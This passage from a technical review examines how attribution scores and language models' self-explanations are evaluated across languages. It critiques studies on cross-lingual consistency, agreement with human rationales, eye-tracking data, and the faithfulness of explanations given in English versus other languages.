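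Their second experiment is stronger because it intervenes in the model. For 148 reading questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian, they copied its activations at a single layer from the English run into the Italian one. Doing this at layer 14 of 32 corrected 69 per cent of the answers. As a control, they copied activations from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. For 41 per cent of the questions, only the activations from the matching question corrected the answer. So in many of these failures the model hadn't formed the representation in Italian that it formed in English, and there is little reason to expect the same importance scores.

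This suggests that the consistency test's premise is safest when the model is right in both languages, and safer for Spanish or German than for Hindi or Thai, where Ravisankar and colleagues found less alignment. The premise could still be false, because we can't tell from similar representations in the middle layers which words produced them. The researchers' alignment measure can also overstate alignment. At layer 14, it counted 93 per cent of the Hindi stories as aligned, while a stricter version counted 65 per cent.

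Other studies of translated inputs reach compatible results without scoring tokens. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models answer more consistently between languages in which they represent the same people, places and things in matching ways. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) computes importance scores for neurons inside the model instead of words in the text. These scores are almost the same for similar languages and differ slightly for dissimilar ones, and they correlate moderately with the consistency of the answers. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) distinguishes agreement between answers from agreement between the reasoning that models write out, since a model can reach the same answer in two languages with different supporting claims or steps in a different order.

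### A stricter version of the test

Someone who wants to use translations anyway can remove several of these problems at little cost:

1. Keep only the texts for which the model predicts the same class in both languages with high confidence, and explain that class in both. Ju and colleagues recommend leaving out uncertain predictions for the same reason.
2. Score whole words, keep the signs, and add up the scores within groups of aligned words.
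3. For a sampling method, compute the scores twice on the same English texts. The correlation between the two runs is a practical upper limit.
4. Repeat the test with embedding lengths, with word lengths, and with a copy of the model whose weights are random. Zaman and Belinkov didn't try random weights, which would show how much consistency survives when the model has learned nothing.
5. Report the result for each language next to its own controls.

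The last step matters because the normal range of scores differs between language pairs. *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, which compares written reasoning, adjusts its similarity scores separately for each pair for the same reason. In Swahili, gradient times input reaches 0.49, but the control, embedding length, reaches 0.52, so the 0.49 gives no reason to trust the scores. In Thai, gradient times input reaches only 0.28, but that is above the control's 0.21.

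## Comparing the scores with the words human readers mark

Plausibility tests measure how well the scores agree with the words people mark as the reasons for a label. High agreement doesn't show that the scores are faithful. Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between agreement and faithfulness on English data.

### Measuring agreement on tokens and on words

Average precision goes down the ranking from the highest score. At each marked item, it notes what share of the items so far are marked, and then it averages these shares. With *R* marked items and P(*k*) for the share of marked items among the top *k*:

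AP = (1/*R*) Σ over the ranks *k* of the marked items of P(*k*)

F1 and Jaccard overlap compare the items people marked with a rationale, the set of items picked using the scores. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of picked items that people marked and recall is the share of marked items that were picked. Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. ROC AUC, which needs no rationale, is the probability that a random marked item scores higher than a random unmarked one.

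Suppose an annotator marks *desagradable* ("unpleasant") and *caro* ("expensive") in *El hotel es desagradable y caro*, and a method returns these invented scores:

| Token | El | hotel | es | desa | grada | ble | y | caro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Marked | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |

The marked tokens rank first, second, fourth and eighth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/8)/4 = 0.81. If we add up the scores of each word's pieces, *desagradable* scores 0.29 and the two marked words rank first and second, so average precision is 1. For F1 and Jaccard overlap in the table below, we use the *k* highest-scoring items as the rationale, where *k* is the number of items the annotator marked.

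| Measure | Tokens | Words | Random scores, tokens | Random scores, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ROC AUC | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Splitting words into tokens makes good scores look worse here and random scores look better, because four of the eight tokens are marked but only two of the six words are. If the tokeniser had split an unmarked word instead, the results for random scores would have fallen. Only ROC AUC gives random scores the same value in every case.

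The share of marked text also differs between datasets. In the grammar part of *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), rationales make up 29.8 per cent of the English input and 20.7 per cent of the Chinese. Picking rationales of the same size at random would give an F1 of about 0.30 in English and 0.21 in Chinese, so an F1 of 0.40 would be a much better result in Chinese than in English. For tasks that need factual knowledge, the Chinese share is larger, at 51.5 per cent compared with 45.8 per cent in English.

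### Building e-XNLI without annotators

Few languages have such marks, so Zaman and Belinkov, in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, generated them for XNLI, the set of sentence pairs in 15 languages that they used for their consistency test. They call the result e-XNLI and built it in four steps:

1. Find the attribution method that agrees best with people on e-SNLI, a similar English dataset with human highlights. The norm of the gradient shared first place with two close variants, each with a mean average precision of 0.655.
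2. Compute these scores for the English part of XNLI with mBERT.
3. Mark every word that scores above 0.167, the threshold that gave the best F1 on e-SNLI for a different, English-only model.
4. Transfer the marks to the other 14 languages with a word-alignment program.

Comparing scores with the words people mark has some value in itself, because it exposes at least one uninformative score. Embedding length ignores the prediction, yet it did almost as well as the best method on cross-lingual consistency. Its agreement with human readers on e-SNLI was only 0.437.

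To check the marks, Zaman and Belinkov sampled 30 examples in each of four languages and had NLP researchers (themselves and a colleague) correct the highlights. They then compared the automatic marks with the corrected ones:

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

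These figures are probably too favourable, because people who edit existing highlights tend to leave doubtful ones alone. The check also excluded examples the model misclassified, so it may cover fewer than 30 examples per language. Russian scores higher than English even though its marks were copied from the English ones, and copying can hardly improve them. The difference must come largely from the choice of examples or from the annotators, so the gap between Arabic and Turkish may mean little too.

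### Labels made by the method under test

Zaman and Belinkov also computed how well gradient norms agree with the e-XNLI marks in each language. Agreement is 1.0 in English because the same scores produced the marks. In the other languages, the comparison shows whether mBERT's scores for a translation pick out the words that its scores picked out in English. This is another consistency test, and the only human judgement in it is the choice of method and threshold.

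If mBERT relies on a comma in an English sentence, e-XNLI marks the comma in all 15 languages. A method that ignored the comma and instead highlighted the words a German reader would choose would score lower. e-XNLI also can't fairly compare attribution methods, because it favours methods whose scores resemble gradient norms.

### Why Thai gets 0.93 and Chinese 0.54

Mean average precision on e-XNLI varies widely. The table gives it next to mBERT's accuracy on the task.

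| Language | Accuracy | Agreement | Language | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.55 | 0.932 | Turkish | 0.63 | 0.665 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.766 | Arabic | 0.66 | 0.663 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.739 | Hindi | 0.61 | 0.604 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.732 | Swahili | 0.51 | 0.580 |
| Bulgarian | 0.70 | 0.701 | Urdu | 0.59 | 0.575 |
| Greek | 0.67 | 0.696 | Vietnamese | 0.70 | 0.572 |
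| Russian | 0.69 | 0.686 | Chinese | 0.70 | 0.543 |

Across eleven of these languages, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.95. Including Thai, Chinese and Vietnamese, the only languages in the table whose spaces don't separate words, lowers it to 0.05. Thai lies far above the trend, and Chinese and Vietnamese lie far below it.

Zaman and Belinkov don't say how they divided Thai or Chinese text into words, but using units larger or smaller than words would explain all three exceptions. mBERT's tokeniser first puts spaces around every Chinese character, but not Thai ones. A program that then splits the text at spaces and treats each piece as a word gets single characters in Chinese, syllables in Vietnamese and whole phrases in Thai.

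With so few units, even random scores usually get a high average precision. For example, they average 0.81 on a Thai sentence with two of its three phrases marked, compared with 0.35 on a 20-word sentence with five words marked. If all three phrases are marked, average precision is 1 whatever the scores. This would happen often, since a long phrase counts as marked if any of its words matches a marked English word.

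In Chinese and Vietnamese, the units would be smaller than words, so the alignment program would have to match each half of a word separately and might transfer the mark to only one half.

The same explanation may also account for Thai's last place in the consistency test, since one long phrase would give many English words the same score. This is an inference, but anyone with the data could check it by shuffling the scores within each sentence and recomputing average precision. If shuffled scores also reach about 0.9 in Thai, the 0.932 provides no information about mBERT.

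### Danish, English and Italian film reviews

In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) machine-translated 250 English film-review sentences into Danish and Italian and corrected the translations by hand. Two native speakers per language marked the passages that support the sentiment and ranked up to five words by importance.

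To check that the marks were useful, nine people guessed the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the marked passages highlighted and 70 per cent without. This check is useful because marks can look reasonable and still leave out what decides the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested on six datasets whether a model can predict the human label from the marked words, and warns that human rationales can fail as a standard.

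Jørgensen and colleagues scored the sentences with LIME and SHAP for versions of mBERT and XLM-R trained on one or all of the languages. They used ROC AUC for the passages and rank-biased overlap for the ranked words. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word of two lists, then the top two, then the top three, and gives each step less weight than the one before:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ over *d* = 1, 2, 3, … of *p*^(*d*−1) × (words shared by the two top-*d* lists) / *d*

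With their choice of *p* = 0.68, the first three ranks carry 86 per cent of the weight. These are the averages in per cent:

| Measure | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (ROC AUC), SHAP | 68.9 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Passages (ROC AUC), LIME | 66.2 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Ranked words (RBO), SHAP | 50.9 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Ranked words (RBO), LIME | 52.0 | 51.7 | 49.6 |

The researchers conclude that the models are less often right for the right reasons in Danish, but the evidence is weak. The gap is at most 2.5 points, and retraining the same model gave standard deviations of up to 2.1 points for SHAP's ROC AUC. The highest RBO for SHAP in the whole study (55.9) is also for Danish, with an XLM-R trained on Danish.

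A model's accuracy is also only weakly related to how well its scores agree with the words people mark. The mBERT model trained on English was right on 81 per cent of English sentences and 70 per cent of Danish ones, yet its ROC AUC with SHAP fell only from 68.7 to 67.4. Across all settings, the correlations between accuracy and agreement lie between 0.06 and 0.15. XLM-R was most accurate in English even when trained on another language, but its scores didn't match people's markings better there. Jørgensen and colleagues read this as a sign that the model relies more on spurious cues in English. That may be true, but low agreement alone can't show it, since a model can use sound evidence that annotators didn't mark.

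### How well could any method do?

Annotators don't fully agree with each other, which limits how well scores can agree with them. Jørgensen and colleagues fitted a formula that turns a word's score into the probability that annotators marked it, and tested it on 50 other sentences. The table compares the percentage of words these predictions got right with the percentage on which the two annotators agreed.

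| | Danish | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting that no word is marked | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Best result from LIME or SHAP scores | 72.8 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Second annotator | 88.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

The scores close about a quarter of the gap between the trivial prediction and a second annotator in Danish and English. In Italian they close about 40 per cent, partly because the two Italian annotators agreed least, which made the gap smaller.

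Part of the remaining gap arises because people mark whole phrases. An annotator who marks "deep and meaningful", for example, includes "and", which has no sentiment of its own. Languages that express links like this between words with endings have fewer separate function words, so the same habit would affect their results differently.

It also matters who the annotators are. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) studied whether models agree equally well with different people's rationales, and found no evidence that larger models are fairer in this respect.

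### Amharic, German, Hausa and English posts

In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues (2026) had one trained annotator per language mark positive and negative passages in social media posts and comments, with between about 1,500 and 1,900 texts in each of four languages. Several co-authors reviewed the annotations. The team then computed Integrated Gradients for six models, added up the scores within each word, and compared the sign of each total with the annotations.

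Agreement was low, with F1 mostly between 5 and 25 per cent. Yimam and colleagues name several causes, including mismatches between tokens and words, classifiers that got the sentiment wrong, and scores that change sign within one marked passage. Their threshold of 0 may matter just as much, because it counts nearly every word as positive or negative. If an annotator marks 20 per cent of the words and a method labels every word positive or negative by coin toss, recall is 50 per cent and precision 10 per cent. That gives an F1 of 17 per cent, and many of the results are no better.

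The highest agreement in Amharic, 23.3 per cent, is another warning sign because it came from a BERT model for German. Amharic has its own script, and this model classified Amharic posts much worse than the best model did (a weighted F1 of 67.8 compared with 89.8), so its agreement with human readers is unlikely to come from understanding the words.

English has the lowest agreement with all six models, which is surprising for the language with the most training text. Yimam and colleagues also trained the models to mark the passages themselves, and this helps to locate the cause:

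| Language | Best F1, Integrated Gradients | Best F1, model trained on the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| German | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| Hausa | 16.6% | 39.5% |
| English | 13.2% | 15.8% |

Even models trained on the English annotator's marks could hardly reproduce them, so the low English figure probably has more to do with the posts or the marks than with the attribution method. The English posts come from a study of anti-vaccination discourse and mostly focus on one topic, while the posts in the other languages cover broader topics. The low Hausa figure probably has more to do with the method, because the trained model could predict the marks fairly well and the scores still miss most of them. With only one annotator per language, nobody can tell how much a second annotator would have agreed.

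Comparing models on the same marks avoids this problem, because differences between their scores can't come from the annotator. In German, for example, the F1 of Integrated Gradients ranges from 10.0 per cent for RoBERTa to 23.5 per cent for AfroXLMR-Social, a model adapted to African languages.

### Other datasets

*A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (2022) covers sentiment, textual similarity and reading comprehension in Chinese and English. Its annotators had to mark enough words to support the answer, include all the supporting evidence, and leave out everything else. These rules make different people's marks easier to compare than a general request to mark important words would.

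For abusive language, Resck and colleagues point to a dataset with rationales in Austrian German. *MFTCXplain* (2025) has rationales for hate speech in English, Italian, Portuguese and Persian. It compares them with model-written rationales, which are much longer. The extra length alone lowers the Jaccard overlap. If people mark 3 words and a model lists 15 that include all 3, the overlap is only 0.2.

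### Reading times as a measure of importance

Eye-tracking records how long readers look at each word, so readers don't have to mark anything. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (2022), Morger, Brandl and colleagues compared total reading times with gradient norms and attention in BERT models. They added up the values of each word's tokens to get a score for the word. The rank correlation within sentences reached about 0.8 in German and about 0.5 in Dutch, Russian and one of two English collections.

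Morger and colleagues rightly suspect that these differences depend more on the texts than on the language, so they shouldn't be used to rank the languages. The German readers read physics and biology textbooks, while the Dutch readers and one English group read the same novel. The results for the novel were similar in both languages and unlike those for the other English texts (film reviews and Wikipedia).

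Word length alone also correlates with reading time, at 0.85 in German and 0.61 in Russian, both higher than the models' correlations. Adding up norms tends to give higher scores to words with many tokens, which are often long, so a model's scores could match human reading times without reflecting which words matter in a sentence.

A second analysis probably overstates how much the models add beyond word length. In Dutch, word length and frequency together explain 16 per cent of the variation in reading time, and first-layer attention alone explains 53 per cent. But last-layer attention explains 51 per cent, even though it correlates only weakly with reading time within sentences. This is probably because the analysis pools words from sentences of very different lengths. Morger and colleagues scaled reading times to add up to 1 in each sentence, and attention also divides a fixed total, so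 both are high for every word of a short sentence.

Comparing two models against the same readers is safer. For Dutch and English, first-layer attention matched reading times better in single-language models than in multilingual BERT, but the multilingual model did better for Russian.

Averaging over readers hides how much they differ, so *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) compares attention with the reading times of individual people, using data in 13 languages, and advises future studies to account for individual differences. Even a perfect match would show only that a model's scores resemble reading effort, because people also look longer at rare or difficult words that have no bearing on whether a review is positive.

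## Asking a model to name the important words, in English or in the language of the text

Gradients and attention weights require access to a model's internals, which many commercial providers don't give. Occlusion and Shapley values need only the model's outputs, but computing them requires running the model many times. So users often ask the model which words determined its answer.

A model asked to name the important words answers by writing more text. It may name the words that people usually give as reasons for such a label, whether or not they affected this one. Its answer is therefore not a measurement, unlike the scores from an attribution method, which applies a fixed formula to the model's numbers. The answer also changes with the wording of the question and usually contains no numbers. It does name whole words, though, so the user doesn't have to combine token scores.

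### Putting named words to a removal test

Users can still test the reply by changing the text and asking again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) did this for three kinds of explanation, in which the model lists important words, erases them from the text, or edits the text so that its prediction changes. The most faithful kind depended on the model and the task. For sentiment, edits were most faithful with Llama 2, lists with Mistral and erasures with Falcon 40B. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three kinds of explanation.

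For a list of words, the test could go like this:

1. Ask for the label, and then for a fixed number of words copied from the text.
2. Check that each word occurs in the text exactly as the model wrote it. In Turkish or Finnish, a model may return the dictionary form instead.
3. Delete the words and ask for the label in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.
4. Repeat this with random sets of the same number of words, and compare how often the label changes.

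Counting changed labels can miss words that mattered. If the model names only *desagradable* ("unpleasant") in *El hotel es desagradable y caro*, deleting it leaves *caro* ("expensive"), and the label probably stays negative. The label's probability would show a smaller change. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, asking the same question many times gives an estimate.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to name the important words in English, Danish and Italian film-review sentences. They wrote the prompts in the language of the text and compared the answers with the words people had marked in a study by Jørgensen and colleagues. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The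 exceptions were Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31), and Gemma 3 in Danish (0.33). Both models classified the Danish sentences better than Llama 3.1 did, so poor Danish doesn't explain their low agreement in that language.

In tests on English texts, removing the words that the models named lowered their confidence faster than removing the tokens ranked highest by gradient times input or by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the tokens. But this comparison favours the named words. Brandl and Eberle tried them out on the model and removed them in the order that hurt the prediction most, and the effect was weaker when the order was random. The computed scores also ranked structural tokens highly, such as the marker for the start of the text. So the models did name influential words, but these tests don't show that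 asking works better than calculating.

### English explanations of text in other languages

A company may receive complaints in Hindi and want the explanations in English. *Lost in Interpretation* tests how explaining in English, rather than in the language of the text, affects which words a model names as important. It tests Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset), checking facts (FEVER) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The researchers machine-translated English texts into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Bilingual annotators checked 50 translations per language and found that 86 to 92 per cent fully preserved the meaning.

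The prompt, written in English, asks for a label, one to three short passages copied exactly from the text, and a brief explanation. There are three conditions:

- English text with an English explanation
- text in another language with an explanation in that language
- text in another language with an English explanation

For non-English text, only the requested language of the explanation changes. The passages always have to stay in the language of the text.

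Here comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when a placeholder replaces the passages. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when the placeholder replaces everything else. Higher is better for both. Each pair in the table lists the result for explanations in the language of the text, then the result for explanations in English. Agreement is the F1 overlap with human evidence.

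| Task | Text | Comprehensiveness, Qwen | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Agreement, Qwen | Agreement, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | English | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| | Chinese | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.38 |
| | Hindi | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| | Arabic | 0.66 / 0.48 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
| | Bengali | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.47 |
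| Facts | English | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | Chinese | 0.93 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| | Hindi | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| | Arabic | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.28 |
| | Bengali | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Hate speech | English | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| | Chinese | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.26 |
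| | Hindi | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| | Arabic | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.27 |
| | Bengali | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.25 |

Asking for an English explanation lowers comprehensiveness in all 24 comparisons, 19 of them statistically significant, and raises sufficiency in all 24. Accuracy never changes by more than 0.01. Asking for the explanation before the passages or rewording the prompt makes little difference. Across five versions of the inference prompt, the standard deviation for Qwen in Hindi was about 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.26 between the two explanation languages.

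The 5.7-fold fall in comprehensiveness given in the abstract is the most extreme of the 24 results. It comes from Qwen's fact-checking in Hindi, where masking the passages changed the label in 58 per cent of texts with Hindi explanations and in 10 per cent with English ones (0.579 and 0.101). That fall of 48 percentage points is large in absolute terms too, but the median ratio is only about 1.2, and the ratio for Llama on Arabic hate speech is 1.02 (0.793 to 0.779). Ratios also rank the results badly, since Llama's fact-checking in Arabic has a higher ratio than Qwen's in Chinese (2.6 against 1.9) but a smaller fall (20 points against 43).

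In fact-checking, the models may also have learned the answer in training. Qwen didn't rely on its training for one of the paper's examples, the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, because it changed its label to "not enough info" when a placeholder replaced the evidence. But if a model does confirm other claims from its training, low comprehensiveness is accurate for those claims. This could be why even English text with English explanations scores only 0.27 and 0.20.

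### Could mapping errors explain the fall?

The models copied the passages in the original language in both conditions, so errors in mapping English words back to the text can't have caused the fall. But copying errors might have contributed. If a model translates or paraphrases a passage despite the instruction, the program may find nothing to mask, in which case the label stays the same. The paper doesn't report how often the copies were exact or how long the passages were.

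The amount of text the model names could matter too. In one Hindi example, Qwen named "it was raining" and "took an umbrella" when its explanation was in Hindi, but only "it was raining" when it was in English. Unsurprisingly, masking both phrases changed the label and masking just one didn't.

Still, neither problem explains the averages by itself. Shorter or missing passages should also lower sufficiency, because they make it harder to keep the label when only the passages remain, but sufficiency rose in every comparison.

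The researchers interpret lower comprehensiveness with higher sufficiency as a sign of after-the-fact justification. Another explanation is that the prompt for English explanations makes the label harder to change, whatever the program masks. That alone would lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency, if the same prompt produced the labels before and after masking. The paper's results fit this explanation well. In 49 of the 54, the two measures add up to between 0.84 and 1.00, so masking the passages changes nearly as many labels as masking everything else.

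Two controls would help decide between these explanations. The first is to mask random passages of the same length in both conditions. The second is to mask the passages the model named when explaining in English while prompting it to explain in Hindi, and vice versa. The paper includes neither, so it shows convincingly that the language of the explanation changes the test result, but less convincingly that the model names worse evidence.

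The higher agreement with people is also doubtful. Agreement rises in 12 of 16 comparisons for inference and fact-checking, but in only 4 of 8 for hate speech. Hate speech is the only one of the three tasks for which the researchers used words that annotators had highlighted in the text. For inference, they translated the annotators' written explanations and counted any words that also occurred in the input as human evidence. This is why *isliye* ("therefore") counts as evidence in their Hindi example. In their Arabic example, *al-matar* ("the rain") doesn't match the verb *tumtir* ("it rains"), so the rain isn't counted.

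The paper recommends checking explanations in the language of the text and treating English ones as summaries. This is sensible even if the cause of the fall is uncertain, because it is easy to ask for the explanation in Hindi and translate it separately.

Whether a model's answers are less faithful in English depends on the model. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) compares models' answers about whether a mathematics problem is solvable with a small classifier's predictions from their internal activations. For Gemma and Qwen, the two agree less often in English than in French or Greek, but for Llama 3.1 they agree most often in English.

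### Edits that change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the text that changes the prediction, such as replacing *desagradable* with *agradable* ("pleasant"). The changed words show what the prediction may depend on. Running the model on the edited text tests this directly, using a normal sentence instead of one with gaps.

A model can't always find an edit that changes its own prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make such edits to English texts. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the prompt made a model name the key words before editing, the edits matched human marks better but changed the prediction less often. English explanations of Hindi text likewise looked more human but reflected the model's behaviour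 less well.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended such edits to Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) wrote the edits, but the predictions came from a separate classifier, multilingual BERT. The study therefore tests how well one model can explain another's predictions. Each model was prompted in English and either edited the non-English text directly or edited the English version and then translated the result.

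Wang and colleagues call an edit valid if it changes the classifier's label. The table shows the percentage of valid edits, averaged over the three models.

| Language | Inference, direct | Inference, translated | Topics, direct | Topics, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47 | – | 89 | – |
| Arabic | 40 | 44 | 89 | 88 |
| German | 42 | 45 | 78 | 90 |
| Spanish | 45 | 46 | 79 | 85 |
| Hindi | 39 | 43 | 85 | 88 |
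| Swahili | 36 | 44 | 88 | 88 |

Translated edits changed the label more often than direct edits in 22 of the 30 comparisons for individual models. But translation rewords the whole sentence, so the label may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. On the Swahili inference texts, average similarity to the original falls from 0.89 for direct edits to 0.32 for translated ones. Too many words change at once to tell which ones are important.

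A changed label also doesn't mean that the edit makes sense. Native speakers gave Qwen's Swahili translations of the topic texts 7.9 out of 100 for preserving the meaning, yet these texts changed the label 93 per cent of the time. Any change of label counts, even to a topic other than the one requested. A classifier that picked one of the task's seven topics at random would therefore change the label in 6/7, or 86 per cent, of cases, about as often as in the table. In Arabic, the classifier got only 38 per cent of the original topics right.

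Anyone who uses translated edits should also translate the unedited English text with the same model and check that the translation keeps the original label. Comparing the two translations then gives a better idea of which words affected the label.

Wang and colleagues found four recurring errors in the direct edits:

- The model returns existing text instead of an edit. This happened in 6.7 per cent of topic texts and 2.1 per cent of inference texts.
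- It adds a negation and leaves the rest alone, which often fails to change the label.
- It contradicts itself. In a German example, people are called out to see what is flying, and an added sentence says that they weren't allowed to look outside.
- It answers in the wrong language, usually English. This is more common when the text is in Arabic or Swahili, and the English prompts may contribute to it.

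Edits can also be incomplete. The German and Spanish edits changed the topic of a sentence about a footballer from sport to travel by replacing "joined" with a verb of travel and "three seasons ago" with "three years ago". The Swahili edit changed the verb but kept "three seasons ago". A program can detect copied text and text in the wrong language, but finding contradictions and incomplete edits requires someone who reads the language.
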